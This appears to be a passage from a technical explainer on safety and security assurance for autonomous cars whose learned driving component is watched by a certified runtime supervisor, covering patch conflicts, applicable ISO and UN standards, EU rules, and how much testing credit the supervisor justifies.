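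Some assumptions can't be checked before the car is on the road. The National Academies note, for example, that anyone estimating how well a system detects unfamiliar objects must assume that the test objects represent those it will meet later. Brat and Pai therefore suggest that the system check parts of its assurance argument during operation, where possible. The car could measure its deceleration whenever it brakes firmly and lower its top speed if the brakes get weaker. Brat and Pai also recommend recording the monitor's data for later analysis, which would help investigators tell an attack from a fault.

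### Where the safety and security arguments clash

The 3,000 hazards tested without a miss support a claim about ordinary driving, but they provide little evidence about security because an attacker will look for a case the testers left out. A security claim should state the attacker's access, the effort and the outcome, for instance that four experts with access to a service port failed to reach the brakes in eight weeks. That result shows only what those experts could do with those tools, and it loses value once somebody publishes a better method. In July, ISO/SAE (2026) had a draft specification for grading cybersecurity assurance and the feasibility of attacks.

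Software patches cause another conflict. Security engineers want to close a known hole within days, but safety engineers traditionally change a critical system as little as possible, because any change can invalidate the evidence that it is safe. If a patch to the supervisor adds 50 milliseconds to each decision, the car travels another 0.75 metres before braking, and the certified stopping distance is wrong. If the manufacturer waits six weeks for a complete retest, attackers can use the hole in the meantime.

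The manufacturer can reduce the conflict by keeping the code that handles outside messages separate from the code that decides when to brake. It can then patch the message-handling code often and retest only how those patches affect the braking code. It can also lower the fleet's speed or close the vulnerable connection until the tests are finished.

Authentication creates a smaller conflict between safety and security. A security engineer wants the car to reject any remote stop command without a valid code. A safety engineer worries that the codes may have expired when the operator urgently needs to stop the fleet. The team has to settle such conflicts in one document, because two separate assurance cases could each be sound and still require opposite behaviour.

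### Standards for cars

If the example car hits a lorry, the relevant standard depends on the cause. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions and expressly excludes how well a correctly working system performs. ISO 21448 fills that gap by covering "functional insufficiencies" (ISO, 2022), but it excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety-related systems that use AI (ISO, 2024). Attacks fall under ISO/SAE 21434 (ISO/SAE, 2021), the source of the threat analysis used for the supervisor. In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, Krzeszewski (2025) expected work on the standard's next edition to start in 2026.

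| Cause of the crash | Standard and current edition | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor's processor failed | ISO 26262:2018 | ISO opened a 12-week ballot on a draft of Part 8 on 14 October 2026 |
| The sensors worked as designed, but their range was too short | ISO 21448:2022 | ISO began a working-draft study in July 2026 |
| The neural network didn't recognise the lorry | ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | ISO registered general requirements for a multi-part standard in October 2026 |
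| Somebody falsified the distance | ISO/SAE 21434:2021 | Krzeszewski expects the second edition to take at least three years |

A crash may have several of these causes at once. A supervisor that satisfies ISO 26262 may still have a sensor that is easy to spoof, so a certificate for one standard is weak evidence that it meets the others.

Outside the car industry, the closest match is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024). It describes conventional safety functions that keep AI-controlled equipment safe, which is what a supervisor does. The report offers guidance, but a planned specification, TS 22440, would set requirements on the same subject, according to the German standards body DIN. The comment period for a draft of the specification's third part, which contains examples, closed in April 2026.

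### Legal requirements and government guidance

Standards are usually voluntary, but in countries that apply UN Regulation 155, manufacturers can't get a new type of car approved unless it meets the regulation's cybersecurity rules. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires a risk assessment that covers individual parts and their interactions, and security tests before approval. The approval authority must also test a vehicle itself, focusing on the risks rated high. The regulation's list of threats includes falsifying settings such as brake data, which the example car's supervisor relies on.

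After approval, the manufacturer has to report on attacks and defences at least once a year, renew the certificate for its security management every three years, and notify the authority of any modification that affects cybersecurity. The authority can accept the change or require more tests, so a security patch could reopen an approval. The UK's Vehicle Certification Agency says the regulation maps closely to ISO/SAE 21434. It also points to a separate regulation, number 156, for software updates.

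Robotaxi companies often add their equipment to another manufacturer's car. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) lists a July proposal for guidance on such conversions. Under the proposal, a conversion would need a new approval unless the manufacturer gave clear evidence that the original approval remained valid.

A further UN regulation will cover automated driving itself. The UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), but it isn't yet in force. The United Nations received the text, draft Regulation 185, on 28 July, and countries then have six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Manufacturers will have to submit a safety case and show that their driving systems don't pose an unreasonable risk. Test environments, including simulators, must meet strict credibility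 criteria (UN News, 2026). A simulated test of the supervisor would therefore need evidence that the simulated brakes and lidar behave like the real ones.

The United States doesn't use this approval system, so the robotaxis in San Francisco and Phoenix don't need these approvals. The GlobalAutoRegs entry *ADS* (2026) describes a global technical regulation with similar requirements, intended for countries both inside and outside the approval system.

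Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure against attacks such as data poisoning. Under the article, backup and fail-safe plans are one way to achieve robustness, so a supervisor can count towards compliance. The article doesn't apply directly to cars, which have their own EU approval rules, but the European Commission has to take its requirements into account when it writes new rules for cars.

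In December 2025, CISA, its Australian counterpart and other partner agencies published four principles on AI in industrial control, which covers factories and power plants. One principle is to include oversight and fail-safe mechanisms. The guidance is voluntary, and these mechanisms are meant to be used in addition to choosing and testing the AI carefully.

### Does a certified supervisor justify lower demands on the learned component?

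The first argument for placing lower demands on a learned component with a supervisor is that it needs less testing. Suppose the target is no more than one crash in 10 million hours. Without a supervisor, a manufacturer would need about 30 million crash-free hours to show this with 95 per cent confidence, which would take a hundred cars 82 years at ten hours a day. If a supervisor misses only one hazard in 1,000, the learned component can create one hazard every 10,000 hours and still meet the target. The same cars could demonstrate that rate in a month.

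ASTM F3269-21, the aviation standard for runtime assurance, supports this approach. Brat and Pai say it recommends supervisors for functions that haven't gone through the usual development checks. The National Academies concluded in 2025 that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards. Using such components in critical roles would be hard to justify without giving credit for a supervisor.

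Brat and Pai nevertheless recommend that a supervisor never replace the checks on the component it supervises, because safety has to be shown for the combined system and the two may interact in unexpected ways. They also point to a warning in the ASTM standard itself against using a supervisor to make up for a poorly designed function. They argue that without the usual checks, nobody could tell whether the function was poorly designed.

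The calculation also assumes that the supervisor's miss rate stays at one in 1,000 whatever the learned component does, but the experiment by Terrosi and colleagues shows that it may not. Hazards outside the takeover rule matter even more. If only 1 per cent of the learned component's hazards are closed lanes, floods or other situations that a distance rule ignores, the car crashes about once in 910,000 hours, 11 times as often as the target allows. Failures that the learned component and the supervisor share raise the crash rate in the same way, and an attacker can look for them.

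Relaxing the requirement also leads to more takeovers. If 1,000 cars each drive ten hours a day, one hazard per 10,000 hours leads to one takeover a day. If the manufacturer relaxed the requirement to one hazard per 100 hours, there would be 100 takeovers a day, each of which could cause a rear-end collision or block a road.

These objections rule out a general discount but not a separate one for each hazard. For the example car, the credit could look like this:

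| Hazard | Credit for the supervisor | Demand on the learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary lorry within the lidar's proven range | Up to the miss rate measured in joint tests | Lower |
| Pedestrian stepping into the lane | Only for cases the rule covers in tests | Slightly lower |
| Closed or flooded lane | None | Full |
| Object designed to deceive both sides | None, unless another independent sensor detects it | Full |
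| Intruder in the learned component's software | For collisions the rule prevents, if the separation passed its tests | Full security checks, because the intruder can still cause other harm |

After each update, the manufacturer would lose the credit until it had repeated the paired tests. Repeating them would be more work than certifying the supervisor once, but far less than driving for 82 years.
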